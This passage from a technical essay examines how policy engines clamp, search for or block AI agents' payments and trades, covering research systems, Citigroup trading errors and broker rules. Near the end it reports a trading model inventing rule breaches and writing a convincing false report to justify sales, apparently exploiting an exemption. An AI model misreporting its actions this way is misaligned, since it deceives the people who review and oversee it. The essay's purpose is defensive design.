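5. Limit how much the account trades at once.
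6. Check all the rules again and reduce exposure further if necessary.

Each stage may only reduce the requested exposure, and a final check rejects any result that still breaks a rule. With a cap of 45%, the draft of 60% A, 30% B and 10% C becomes 45% A, 30% B, 10% C and 15% cash. Because the engine never buys anything that the strategies did not request, its changes to a payment or a customer's savings are much easier to explain than those made by a projection.

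Reducing positions doesn't always reduce risk, however. A short position gains when a price falls, and traders often use one to offset a purchase. The system allows no short positions in mainland Chinese shares. If its strategies call for buying one Chinese share and shorting a similar one, the first stage removes the short position and leaves the purchase with nothing to offset it.

The fifth stage can also prevent the second from bringing a holding down to its cap. Suppose the account already holds 60% in A, the cap is 45% and the account may sell at most 10% of its total value at once. The second stage sets the target at 45%, but the fifth lets the holding fall only to 50%, which is still above the cap. The sixth stage can't sell more without breaking the trading limit, so the final check has to reject the result, and the holding stays at 60%.

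Chen and colleagues gave most of the competing methods the same adjustment stage to make the comparison fair, so their tests compare the strategies and don't measure how well this kind of clipping works.

### Trading as little as possible

An account that already breaks a rule needs a different starting point, because there may be no proposal to stay close to. Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *FinSkillBench*, test agents on investment tasks, and one of them is to bring a portfolio back within a client's written rules with as little trading as possible. They measure trading by turnover, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in weight:

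turnover = ½ Σ|new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ|

Minimum-turnover repair measures the change from what the account holds now, whereas projection measures it from what the agent proposed. The difference matters if someone uses minimum-turnover repair for the wrong purpose. For example, say an account holds 40%, 40% and 20% in our three funds, and the agent proposes 60%, 30% and 10%. The current holdings already respect the 45% cap, so the repair that requires the least trading is to make no trades, which has the same effect as a hard block.

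Minimizing turnover makes more sense for an account that has drifted over a limit, since every trade costs money and may trigger tax. But it leaves much of the choice open. One reference solution in Bek and colleagues' tests cuts the holding in the insurer AIG from 15% to 5% and buys 3% of Zebra Technologies, which the account had not held before. Buying 3% of any other permitted share instead would produce the same turnover. The other limits may narrow the choice, and after that it depends on details of the solver. A company could add a second criterion, such as moving money into cash first, then existing holdings, and new shares only if nothing else works.

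These repairs suit software that an engine can run itself. On Bek and colleagues' 40 remediation tasks, eight models scored an average of 0.44 out of 1 without a solver or instructions, and 0.56 with both. The scores somewhat understate the agents' ability, because 40% of the mark depends on trading the same shares in the same direction as the reference solution. An agent that restored compliance by trading a different share would lose points. Still, an agent with a solver may fail to use it correctly, while an engine calls it the same way every time.

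### When no permitted amount exists

Every method so far assumes that some set of amounts satisfies all the rules. There may be none, even if each rule looks sensible. For example, if an account may hold only three funds and no cash, a cap of 30% per fund limits the total to 90%, so the account can't reach 100%. In Bek and colleagues' portfolio tasks, 48 of 144 optimisation problems had no solution. These were all the problems at the hardest level, which applied tight limits on sectors, trading and market exposure to a list of just 30 shares.

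The engine should then refuse the order and leave the account as it is. It must not use the numbers the solver had reached when it stopped, because they break at least one rule. It should do the same when the solver runs out of time, but record the two cases separately, because a longer search might find an answer after a timeout, while the first case requires somebody to change a rule.

A useful refusal also identifies the rules that conflict. If the message is "Three funds at 30% each cannot add up to 100%" rather than "No permitted portfolio", a person can see that the fix is to allow a fourth fund or some cash. The engine shouldn't make that choice itself by loosening whichever rule is easiest. If a company wants some limits to be flexible, it can rank them in advance, so that the engine relaxes a target for low trading before a legal limit or something the customer has forbidden.

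Refusing orders is not enough when an account is already in breach, as in the example where the account holds 60% in A and can sell only 10% at a time. The engine could apply Zhou and colleagues' rule and accept a sale that reduces the breach without creating a new one. Similarly, a block in SAE can still allow orders that only reduce a position.

Paying nothing usually complies with a payment policy, so a compliant amount almost always exists. If a budget of 100 euros is used up and the agent proposes to spend 70, an engine that clamps payments to the remaining budget will reduce the amount to zero. Reporting this as a successful repair would lead the agent to believe that it has paid, so the engine should report a refusal. A company may also want to set a minimum and have the engine refuse any payment that would be reduced below it.

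Many conflicts don't depend on the agent's proposal, so a company can find them before any money is involved. When creating their scenarios, Kukreja and colleagues checked that permitted portfolios existed. An engine could run the same check whenever someone edits a rule. It could also repeat the check as prices change, because a portfolio that satisfied every limit in the morning may have no permitted correction by the afternoon.

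## Repair by searching for a permitted alternative

Reducing the amount doesn't help when a refund is going to the wrong card, or when the agent has asked a customer to pay the wrong bill. The engine has to substitute another card or bill, and because cards have no natural order, it can't project onto the "nearest" one. It can instead try a list of possible edits until one works. An edit works if the policy permits the edited call and the call still serves its original purpose.

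### Trying edits in order

Sankar and colleagues built a search of this kind for LeanGuard. It looks for new arguments x′ such that:

x′ ∈ C, EditOK(x, x′) holds, and D(x′) = allow

Here x stands for the arguments the agent proposed, C is a finite list of candidate edits, EditOK is the test of intent, and D is LeanGuard's ordinary decision. The search can change only the call's arguments, not the tool, the recorded facts or the history of earlier calls. A shield, by contrast, may replace the action with an unrelated safe one.

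The search takes up to 32 candidates, sorted by preference. In the example of the 100-unit budget with 60 already spent, suppose the candidates for the proposed 70 are 60, 50, 40 and 30:

1. LeanGuard refuses the original call, because 60 + 70 = 130.
2. The search tries 60 and then 50, which would bring the total to 120 and 110. Both fail.
3. It tries 40, which brings the total to exactly 100, and Lean proves that the policy permits this call.
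4. The search returns the call for 40 units together with the proof, and never looks at 30.
5. The new call still has to go through LeanGuard's normal check, because the proof holds only for the facts at the time of the search. If another payment has used up the budget in the meantime, LeanGuard refuses the 40 as well.

All of this assumes that EditOK accepts a smaller amount. For an invoice, EditOK should reject every amount except the one owed, so the search would correctly find no repair.

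The result also depends on which candidates the list's author chose. If they had been 45 and 20, the search would have returned 20, although the policy permits twice as much. When the search returns nothing, there may still be a permitted edit that is not on the list.

### What the replay found

Sankar and colleagues ran the search on the 1,613 refusals recorded in their customer-service tests. Changing an argument could fix 252 of them, and the search found a provably permitted edit for 88 of those (35%), in a median of 2 milliseconds per refusal.

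| Refused call | Refusals | With candidates to try | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return with a refund | 65 | 64 | 64 |
| Request to pay a bill | 58 | 58 | 4 |
| Flight change | 52 | 52 | 18 |
| Flight booking | 38 | 18 | 0 |
| Change to the items in an order | 23 | 8 | 0 |
| Other | 16 | 5 | 2 |

The search repaired 64 returns by sending the refund to the order's original payment method, and 18 flight changes by charging a card instead of using a travel certificate. None of the 88 repairs reduced an amount, so the budget example is not typical.

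The search worked best where the policy leaves very few options and the shop's records list them all, such as which card paid for an order. Most bill requests had no permitted alternative, perhaps because the customer had no overdue bill to switch to. For 47 refusals, mainly in bookings and changes to ordered items, the search had no candidates. An engine can't look up which other jacket a customer would like, for example.

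The smaller models made most of the mistakes that an edit could fix. The two smallest, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, account for 179 of the 252 refusals. The largest accounts for six, and the search repaired none of those. This suggests that the search would do little for a company that uses a strong model, at least on ordinary requests.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem as long as a live engine keeps Lean and its mathematical library loaded. The slowest search took 70 milliseconds, and the median time to check a repair was 8 milliseconds. Replaying a batch of refusals took 43 to 50 seconds, most of it spent loading Lean and the library.

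### No agent received a repair

The search ran after the conversations had ended, but in 22 of the 88 cases the agent had later made the repaired call on its own. The task succeeded in 16 of those 22 cases (73%) and in 7 of the other 66 (11%).

This is weak evidence that delivering repairs would help. An agent that works out the right refund method after a refusal is probably also handling the rest of the conversation better, or has a more cooperative customer. Giving the same call to an agent that has lost track of the conversation would fix only that step. Even among the 22, six tasks failed.

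Seven tasks ended with the correct records even though the agent never made the call that the search had found. Some of them might have failed if the engine had made that call automatically.

In the comparison, the search often found the same fix as a successful agent. In one case, the smallest model asked a telephone customer to pay a bill that wasn't overdue, and the search found the overdue one. In a different task involving those bills, the agent received feedback, switched to the overdue bill on its own and succeeded. To learn whether repairs help, researchers would have to give them to agents after a random half of the refusals and compare the results.

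### Permission has a proof, intent has a list

Lean can prove that an edit passes both tests as written. If the policy is right, that proof is nearly all a company needs for the policy test. It establishes much less about the customer's intent, because EditOK is somebody's guess, made in advance, about which changes a customer would accept.

The most common repair shows how uncertain that guess can be. In the refund example from *LedgerAgent*, a customer who had bought a tablet with a gift card explicitly agreed to a refund to their Mastercard. An engine that edits the call would take back the tablet and give the customer shop credit. Some customers would be happy with that, but others would rather keep the tablet.

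If the agent had picked the wrong card, the same edit would be correct. The engine receives an identical call in both cases, and the replay counts don't distinguish between them. LeanGuard would at least detect that the customer had approved something else, so a live repair of this kind would need a new confirmation.

The drawback is more obvious with flight changes, because customers who offer a travel certificate are presumably trying to avoid spending money. Charging their card instead follows the airline's policy and completes the change, but it uses money they may not have meant to spend.

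A better test would consider why each argument has its value. If the customer named the card, EditOK should reject any other card and send the question back. If the agent filled in the card from the records, the engine can correct it more freely. The engine would have to track where each value came from, and a model's summary of the conversation would be a poor source for this.

### Missing steps

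Editing a call's arguments can't add a missing earlier step. To find that step, the search must also cover other tools and sequences of calls, which quickly increases the number of possibilities.

*One Readout, Many Repairs* (2026) divides this larger search into two levels. The first selects which kinds of changes the agent may make to the records, such as a cancellation or an exchange. The second tries different items, arguments and combinations of calls within that selection. The paper also warns that a sequence of calls can run without errors and still not do what the user asked. The number of trials is limited, and for payments they would have to run on a copy of the records.

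Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has the model generate the alternatives. It checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model try again, penalizing repeats of the same violation, until a call complies or it reaches a retry limit. Providers of commercial models don't reveal all the probabilities Agent-C would need for this, so with those models it requests a whole new call instead.

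This search can add a step the model skipped. When a customer, Sofia Li, asks to return a camera, the model may try to open her order before checking who she is. Agent-C rejects that call and steers the model to look up her identity first. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service tasks, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%.

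Agent-C has no separate test of intent. It looks for a compliant call that has a high probability under the model. Such a call will often fit the conversation, but this is not guaranteed. The model can also make no call. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to PayPal for an order paid by credit card. Sonnet 4.5 without a guard tried to make the refund. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person. A search over payment methods would have found the credit card, and the refund would have gone there even though the customer had asked for PayPal.

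Searching also makes loosely written rules more dangerous. The shop's refund policy covers only gift cards already in the customer's account, but the rule that Kamath and colleagues print for Agent-C accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". An attacker's gift card would therefore pass unless another check catches it. An engine that takes candidates only from the customer's account avoids this problem, but a model might take one from a message the attacker planted.

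### AgentSpec's four responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, let the author of each rule choose what happens when an agent breaks it. A rule names an event, such as a bank transfer, then a condition to check and one or more responses:

- `stop` ends the task.
- `user_inspection` asks a person whether to proceed.
- `invoke_action` carries out an action that the rule's author chose in advance.
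- `llm_self_examine` tells the model about the violation and has it generate a corrective action.

In their opening example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. The user has a son called Bob, and may also have a new colleague with that name. The rule asks for confirmation unless the payee is a verified family member. If the user meant the colleague, a search for a permitted payee could select the son, who satisfies the rule, and the money would go to the wrong person.

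Wang and colleagues tested three of the four responses, each in a different field. None of the tests involved money.

For agents that write and run code, the researchers used inspection. The rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers, acting as the user, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run. For a simulated household robot, they used `stop`. The rules cut the share of dangerous tasks the robot completed from as much as 79% in some categories to zero, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

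The predefined actions were for self-driving cars in a simulator. For instance, when a vehicle ahead comes within 10 metres, one rule sets new distances for following, yielding and overtaking. With such rules, the cars obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios that had previously led to violations or left the car stuck. But the quality of the substitute depends on its author. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules, its version of the collision rule made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres. This prevented the collisions, but the abrupt stops might be a problem for a driver behind.

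The paper gives no separate result for corrections generated by the model. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, open-weight models complied with the policies 82.3% of the time with AgentSpec and 37.8% without a guard. They argue that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the records that tools read and change. A refund rule needs those records to check which card the customer used to pay for the order.

### What needs a second check

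Once an engine or a model has produced a new action, the verdict on the old one no longer applies.

| Response | What it guarantees | Check before execution |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The refused action does not run | None, because nothing runs |
| User inspection | A person could have refused | Yes, if the facts may have changed or some rules allow no override |
| Predefined action | The rule's author chose the action | Yes, against all the other rules |
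| Correction by the model | Nothing about the new action | Yes, for both permission and intent |
| LeanGuard's search | The edit passed both written tests on the facts at that moment | Yes, against current facts |
| Agent-C | The new call follows the formal rules | Built in for permission, missing for intent |

Even a predefined replacement action needs to be checked. If a rule replaces every oversized payment with one of 10,000 euros, and only 4,000 euros of the daily budget is left, the replacement breaks the budget rule. AgentSpec's formal definition applies the responses and then lets the agent proceed, and it doesn't require a check of the new action first. The accompanying description has the system look for further violations after each action, which is too late to stop a payment.

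Corrections most need checking when a model writes them. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) compares stopping an agent with prompting it to reconsider, in simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini. Its monitor estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes when this falls below 90%. Without the monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of tasks. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but it completed only 10.4% of tasks. With prompting, it completed 47.7% of tasks, but 14.1% of runs were unsafe. Bad corrections may not explain all of the additional unsafe runs, since an agent that continues also has more chances to make a new mistake.

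*RAIL Guard* (2026) offers some evidence in the other direction. In 31 attempts to revise a plan after safety feedback, no agent switched to a different unsafe call. But with so few attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

Like the guard in Sun and colleagues' TRIAD, a payment engine could check each corrected action before it runs. It could use fixed rules to decide whether the new payment is allowed. It could also compare the new payment with the refused one and reject changes to any field the company hasn't marked as correctable. If the agent responds to a refused invoice payment by paying a different approved supplier, the new payment might pass every rule, but the comparison would catch the change of payee.

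## How automatic correction produces unintended actions

A policy engine can turn a bad action into one that satisfies every rule but still does something nobody wanted, so a final check against the rules won't catch the mistake. These failures have several causes, and each needs its own defence.

### A breach caused by a larger mistake

A Japanese supplier sends an invoice for 1,500,000 yen, which is about 10,000 dollars at 150 yen to the dollar. The agent mistakes the yen for dollars and proposes to pay 1,500,000 dollars. The company limits payments to 50,000 dollars, so an engine that lowers oversized payments to the limit changes the amount to 50,000 dollars, and the company pays five times what it owes.

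As with the misplaced decimal point in an earlier example, the clamp doesn't correct the error, and the amount sent depends only on the limit. The clamp does reduce the overpayment to 40,000 dollars, from the 1,490,000 the company would have overpaid without an engine. A block would have prevented the overpayment entirely, but it would have delayed the payment.

The size of the breach is useful evidence of what went wrong. An amount 30 times the limit probably means a wrong currency, a misplaced decimal point or a forged invoice. Clamping the amount to the limit hides that evidence, because a payment of 50,000 dollars may look ordinary to the next person who sees it.

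One defence is a second threshold, above which the engine blocks the action instead of correcting it. For example, a broker could cut share orders that are up to 10% over the limit and refuse anything larger. For payments, the engine can compare a bill with the supplier's past invoices. If the last 20 were each between $6,000 and $14,000, a person should review a bill for $60,000.

A threshold catches an error only when the payment exceeds it. If the same supplier bills 45,000 yen, about 300 dollars, and the agent again reads yen as dollars, it proposes paying 45,000 dollars. That is within the limit, so the engine approves a payment 150 times the amount owed. To catch the error, the engine has to check the payment against the purchase order. The payment tool can also require the currency as a separate argument, so the engine can refuse a dollar payment to a supplier that bills in yen.

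### Citigroup's basket of 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary made a similar mistake without an AI agent. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, which regulates UK financial markets, the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket worth $444 billion.

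| Stage | Orders | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | 444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | 248 billion |
| Refused by the next system | 7 | 7 billion |
| Passed on for sale | 284 | 189 billion |
| Suspended while selling | 242 | 163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | 1.4 billion |

The first system checked each order separately against hard limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares. It cancelled the 58 orders that exceeded a limit and kept the other 291. Although nobody had designed this as a repair, it worked like one, turning an entirely wrong basket into a smaller one that passed every hard limit.

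The remaining 196 billion dollars was still about 3,400 times what the trader intended, and the mix of shares had changed. The cancelled orders averaged 4.3 billion dollars and the rest 0.7 billion, so the blocks had mostly removed the largest holdings. The trader wanted the basket as a hedge that tracked the index, and the remaining shares would have tracked it poorly even at the right size.

The warnings that applied to the whole basket were soft blocks, which the trader could override. A single pop-up listed 711 messages, 65 of them about hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the rest. The one message about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list, and it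 gave no figure because market data was missing. Missing data had also made another field show minus 58 million, which matched the number the trader expected. A final confirmation box showed the total, about 196 billion dollars, but the trader clicked "OK".

The selling program spread the orders over the day, so only $1.4 billion worth had sold when the trader cancelled them, 14 minutes after placing them. In the first five minutes of selling, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200, and the PRA fined it £33,880,000 for failings in its trading controls over four years.

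The FCA points out that a hard limit on the basket's total value would have cancelled every order. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and the London desk got one, set at 4 billion dollars, 11 days after the incident. The limit has to block an oversized basket rather than reduce it, because a basket cut to 4 billion dollars would still have been 69 times the intended size.

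The teams that were supposed to watch for such errors did not alert the trader, who discovered the mistake in a risk report. The report should have shown a net holding of about 1.1 billion dollars, but it showed a short position of 800 million that was growing quickly. A policy engine could make the same comparison automatically by recording the position it expects after a trade and pausing the agent if the account moves away from it.

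### Orders that belong together

Suppose an agent wants to buy shares for 1,000,000 euros and offset the risk with a short position of the same size in a similar company. A rule caps short positions at 400,000 euros. The result depends on whether the engine treats the two orders separately or together. This is what happens if both shares then fall by 5%:

| What the engine does | Purchase | Short position | Loss |
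|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the short order | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 30,000 |
| Blocks the short order | 1,000,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Cuts both orders | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| Blocks both orders | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the purchase loses 50,000 euros and the short position gains 20,000. Both orders comply with the rules, but the engine has left 600,000 euros exposed. Blocking only the short order would be worse, so a hard block is safe here only if it stops both orders.

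The defence is to have the agent submit linked orders in a single tool call. The engine can then refuse them all or reduce them all by the same factor. With aᵢ for the requested amounts and cᵢ for their limits, that factor is:

k = min(1, c₁/a₁, c₂/a₂, …)

In the example, k is 0.4, which gives the third row. Scaling works for this hedge because the two sides cancel out at any size, but it doesn't work for a group of payments such as a machine and its delivery, because paying 40% of each bill probably gets the company neither.

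The right response also depends on what the account already holds. If the agent bought the shares last week and is now hedging them, a short position of 400,000 euros reduces the loss from 50,000 to 30,000 euros, and refusing it would leave the whole holding exposed. Before applying a group rule, the engine therefore has to check whether the other half of the hedge is still a proposal or already in the account.

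Linked orders can also fail to execute together after the engine has approved them. The PRA describes an example from May 2018, when a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares in one company from another bank to Citigroup. This required a purchase and a sale of equal size at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of 20 million euros.

Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase and split it in two. The first part, for 2,000,000 shares, reached the closing auction with no price limit, and the second came too late. Nobody noticed the rejected sale until afterward, so the purchase had no matching sale and pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

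People made this repair by hand, but a program that handled rejections one at a time could make the same mistake. Citigroup's monitoring system did not link the two orders. Any software that can split or resend an order needs a record of which other orders belong with it.

### Changes the agent doesn't know about

When an engine corrects an action without telling the agent, the agent plans its next step using false information. For example, the engine might cut the payment for the 12,000-euro invoice to 10,000 euros and return the message "payment sent". Later the agent finds the invoice still open in the accounts because the amounts don't match.

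If the agent works out that 2,000 euros is missing, it may send the rest. The supplier then has the full sum, but nobody has reviewed the payment. If the agent concludes that the payment failed, it may propose 12,000 euros again. The engine cuts this to 10,000 as well, and the supplier has now received 20,000 euros for a debt of 12,000, even though each payment was within the limit.

The engine should therefore report every correction as part of the result. For example, it could return the message "Sent 10,000 of 12,000 euros. The remaining 2,000 needs approval. Do not resend." The agent may ignore this message, so the engine also needs its own check, such as adding up the payments for each invoice and refusing any that would take the total above the amount owed. In the example, this check would block a second payment of 10,000 euros. It would not block a payment of the remaining 2,000, so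 the engine would need a separate rule to hold further payments on an invoice after reducing a payment.

Many payment systems let the sender attach a unique identifier to each request, and they ignore a second request with the same identifier. This prevents a double payment when a program repeats a request after a lost connection. It doesn't help when the agent makes a new request for the same bill, because the new request has a new identifier.

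People may also dismiss a notice that appears too often. In November 2020, a software update at Citigroup caused a minor loss by adding price limits to orders that weren't supposed to have them, according to the PRA. Nobody had told the trading desk about the update. A pop-up mentioned the limits, but traders saw it frequently, and the trader handling the orders closed it. The trader found out about the limits only because the orders were taking unusually long to complete.

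Duplicate checks need regular tests. In May 2021, a fault in Citigroup's software sent orders for a single share to an exchange at a rate of about 600 a second. By the time staff stopped it, the software had generated 1,066,493 orders. A duplicate check should have prevented this, but a bug had switched it off along with some redundant checks that staff had asked to remove four months earlier. With the check off, the risk teams saw no alerts. A company can find such a fault by sending a repeated order in a test account.

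### Rules applied in a different order

When an engine applies different kinds of repairs one after another, the result may depend on their order. The order doesn't matter when every repair is an upper limit on the same number, because the lowest limit determines the result.

The earlier draft portfolio has 60% in fund A, 30% in fund B and 10% in fund C. One rule caps each fund at 45%. Another requires at least 10% in cash, and the engine raises any missing cash by reducing all the funds in proportion.

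| | Fund A | Fund B | Fund C | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap first | 45% | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| Cash first | 45% | 27% | 9% | 19% |

Applying the cap first leaves 15% in cash, so the cash rule changes nothing. Setting the cash aside first reduces the funds to 54%, 27% and 9%, and the cap then moves another 9% of the portfolio from fund A into cash, for a total of 19%. Both portfolios comply, but in an account of 100,000 euros the second leaves an extra 4,000 euros uninvested, only because the cash rule comes first in the list.

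When a policy engine makes more than one correction, applying them in the wrong sequence can produce an action that breaks a rule. Suppose an agent proposes to buy 1,050 shares at 48 euros each. The account may trade only in multiples of 100 shares, and no order may exceed 40,000 euros. If the engine applies the value limit first, it gets 833 shares and rounds down to 800, which complies with both rules. If it rounds down first, it gets 1,000 shares and then cuts the order to 833, which isn't a multiple of 100.

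The engine could reapply the rules until the order stops changing, which would turn 833 into 800. But some rules would make this go on forever, such as the earlier pair that cap an order and round it back up. An engine that does this therefore needs a maximum number of passes, after which it refuses the order.

Projection solves for all the rules together, so their sequence doesn't matter, but it may buy more of a fund than anyone requested. A company that prefers simple repairs can fix their sequence, write it down and check every rule again at the end. That check catches the order for 833 shares but not the extra 4,000 euros in cash, because the portfolios with and without the extra cash both comply. The company can find such cases by replaying old orders through the repairs in different sequences whenever it changes a rule. If two sequences give very different results, a person should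 decide which result the rules were meant to produce.

### Repairs for violations that never happened

An agent may also try to correct a problem that doesn't exist. In *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five language models traded shares and cryptocurrencies for about 30 days in April and May 2026. The prices were live, but each account started with $10,000 in simulated money. In one version of the test, the models had to follow written rules, including holding no more than 15% of the account in any single asset and keeping at least 10% in cash.

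On 19 April, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that two cryptocurrencies were over the cap, Ether at 15.10% and Solana at 15.43%. It sold about $62 of Ether and $97 of Solana, and put $169 into Bitcoin. Its report cited the right rule and gave figures for the sales, but the model had made up both breaches. The program that checked the rules found no violation before or after the trades.

A policy engine that checked only the trades would have allowed them, because they stayed within every limit. They cost only about 50 cents, at the benchmark's estimate of 0.15% per trade. In a real account, unnecessary sales could also trigger tax, and an agent that invented a larger breach would sell more. The well-organised report makes the problem worse, because a reviewer who doesn't check the figures could easily believe it.

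The rules may have encouraged this. They discourage trades below 10% of the account and penalise an agent that makes no trade in two decisions in a row. But they exempt small trades that restore compliance, so an agent can justify a small trade by claiming a breach. This is a guess, and a single case can't establish it. Even so, a company that exempts corrective trades from some of its limits shouldn't let the agent decide which trades qualify.

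The engine can defend against this by calculating breaches from its own records. When the agent proposes a trade as a repair, the engine checks for a recorded breach that the trade would reduce. If it finds none, it returns the actual figures to the agent and applies the ordinary rules to the trade.

Such an engine would still allow genuine repairs. On 1 May, the same model's cash was at 9.92%, just below the minimum, and its Ether was at 15.06%, just above the cap. The model sold $60 of Ether, which brought cash to 10.51% and Ether to 14.47%.

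Genuine repairs can also go wrong. On the first day of the test, Qwen3-Max bought $1,500 of Ether, exactly 15% of its account. A price rise then pushed the holding to 15.69%. The model cut it back to exactly 15%, which left no margin for another rise.

In the same session, Qwen3-Max proposed buying $1,512 of Solana, again 15% of the account, although it already held $1,284 of it. Together, they would have made up 27.74% of the account. The purchase doesn't appear in the account's records, but an engine that compared only the new order with the cap would not have flagged it. GPT-5.4 made a similar error in May, when it assumed that adding $600 to a holding of 13.66% would keep it below 15%. The rule checker calculated that the holding would reach 19.44%.

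In the test, the models' pass rates on the hard rules ranged from 61% for Qwen3-Max to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhao and colleagues found that breaches of the 15% cap often came from adding up existing holdings, new orders and price changes incorrectly. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested and may be better at this arithmetic. An engine can do the sum itself and reject any order that would take the total holding over the cap.

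### Approving one action and running another

Approval drift occurs when a person approves one action and a different one runs. Correcting an action after it has been approved causes this. Suppose a customer approves the draft portfolio above, and the engine then projects it onto the 45% cap, which raises the holding in fund C by three-quarters. The log contains an approval and a compliant portfolio, so nothing looks wrong unless somebody compares the approved portfolio with the corrected one. Drift can also occur without a correction, when a program looks up part of the action again after the approval and the information has changed.

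Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Execution*, define the property that prevents this. With S for the set of actions a person has approved and X for the actions that run under that approval, they require:

X ⊆ S

An exact approval covers a single action, so S has one member. A scoped approval covers a range of actions, such as any purchase of up to 1,000 shares in one company at 51 euros or less.

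The engine binds each approval to the action's exact arguments. For a payment, it would store the amount, currency, payee, bank account and invoice number with the approval. It can then execute that stored copy, which no other program can change, or compare the final action with the approval at the moment of execution, with no opportunity for a change between the comparison and execution. Zhu and colleagues tested five fixes of these kinds on released software. The fixes prevented all 60 of the unapproved effects the researchers attempted, and approved actions still ran.

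Binding ensures that the right action runs but doesn't limit how often. An approved payment could run twice and match the approval both times, so Sankar and colleagues also make each LeanGuard confirmation valid for only one use.

An engine that corrects actions should therefore do so before anyone approves them. It shows the person the corrected version with the changes marked, and stores the version they approve. Just before execution, it checks the rules again but can only allow or refuse the action. If the price has changed or the budget is gone, the engine has to request a new approval.

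Scoped approvals reduce repeated approval requests, which would be a nuisance in a fast market. If the customer has approved buying up to 1,000 shares and the account has enough cash for only 950, the engine can buy 950 without asking again. The approval may or may not also give legal authority for a changed payment.

A scope can also be too wide to protect anyone. If a customer approves "rebalance my account as needed", the approval covers almost any trade, including the sales DeepSeek made to fix breaches that didn't exist.

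## Whether a corrected order or payment is authorised

Tying an approval to an action's exact arguments lets a company show what somebody approved, but it doesn't settle who is liable when a different action runs. If a finance director approves a payment of 12,000 euros and the policy engine sends 10,000, who bears any loss depends on whether the smaller payment is the company's own instruction or somebody's mistake.

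The relevant rules were written for brokers, exchanges and banks and don't mention policy engines, so how they apply to one has to be inferred. Whether a correction is authorised depends largely on who runs the engine. A company may change its own payment before sending it, but its bank generally may not change the payment afterwards.

### Brokers reject orders over a limit

A US broker with direct access to an exchange must check every order before it reaches the market. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires controls that block orders above a customer's credit threshold and stop erroneous orders by rejecting those that exceed price or size limits or look like duplicates. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which give the staff's views and are not law, these requirements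 apply equally to orders typed by a trader and those generated by a computer.

If a broker's limit is 1,000 shares and an agent proposes to buy 1,200, the broker has to keep that order off the exchange. The rule has no provision for sending an order for 1,000 instead, but it doesn't expressly forbid that either, since the oversized order would still never reach the market. The smaller order would arguably be a new one, and the broker would need the customer's authority to place it.

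A customer's own policy engine can't replace the broker's check. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of its checks, and it may use another company's software only if that company is independent of the customer. So even if the customer's engine has cut an order to 1,000 shares, the broker still checks it, possibly against a lower limit.

Brokers can let through legitimate orders that exceed a limit. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes good practice for soft blocks, in which staff follow written steps and record why they released an order, and a supervisor separately reviews their reasons. A broker can also raise a customer's credit limit temporarily, as long as it approves and documents the increase and later restores the old limit. In both cases the broker changes its own verdict or limit and leaves the customer's order unchanged.

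EU law takes a similar approach. Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to automatically block or cancel orders outside set price limits and to keep unusually large orders out of the market. A firm may still submit a blocked order, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, whereas Citigroup's trader dismissed the warnings in 2022 by clicking through them. Article 15 also requires a limit on how many times a strategy can execute repeatedly, after which the system shuts down until a member of staff turns it back on. This control would stop an agent that kept repeating the same trade, even if each order was small.

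### Who chose the new size

A broker that picks a different number of shares may also be exercising discretion over the customer's account. FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, which replaced Rule 2510, requires the customer's prior written authorisation for such discretion. The authorisation must name the individual who receives it, and the firm must accept the account in writing. The firm must also approve each discretionary order promptly in writing and review the account often for trades that are too large or too frequent.

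If a customer orders a definite amount of a specified security, the broker may choose when to buy it and at what price without written authorisation, normally until the end of that business day. This exception doesn't cover the amount, so a broker can't rely on it when its engine cuts an order from 1,200 shares to 1,000.

One can reasonably argue that a clamp involves no discretion, because it applies a formula and a customer who has ticked a box marked "reduce my orders to the limit" has made the decision in advance. That argument is strongest when the customer knows the limit and can work out the result. It is much weaker for a projection. In the earlier portfolio example, projection bought 7,500 euros more of fund C than the agent had proposed, only because somebody had chosen to measure distance by squared changes. Few customers would recognise that as their instruction. The rule also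 refers to a stated individual, and it is unclear how a broker would name one if a solver made the choice.

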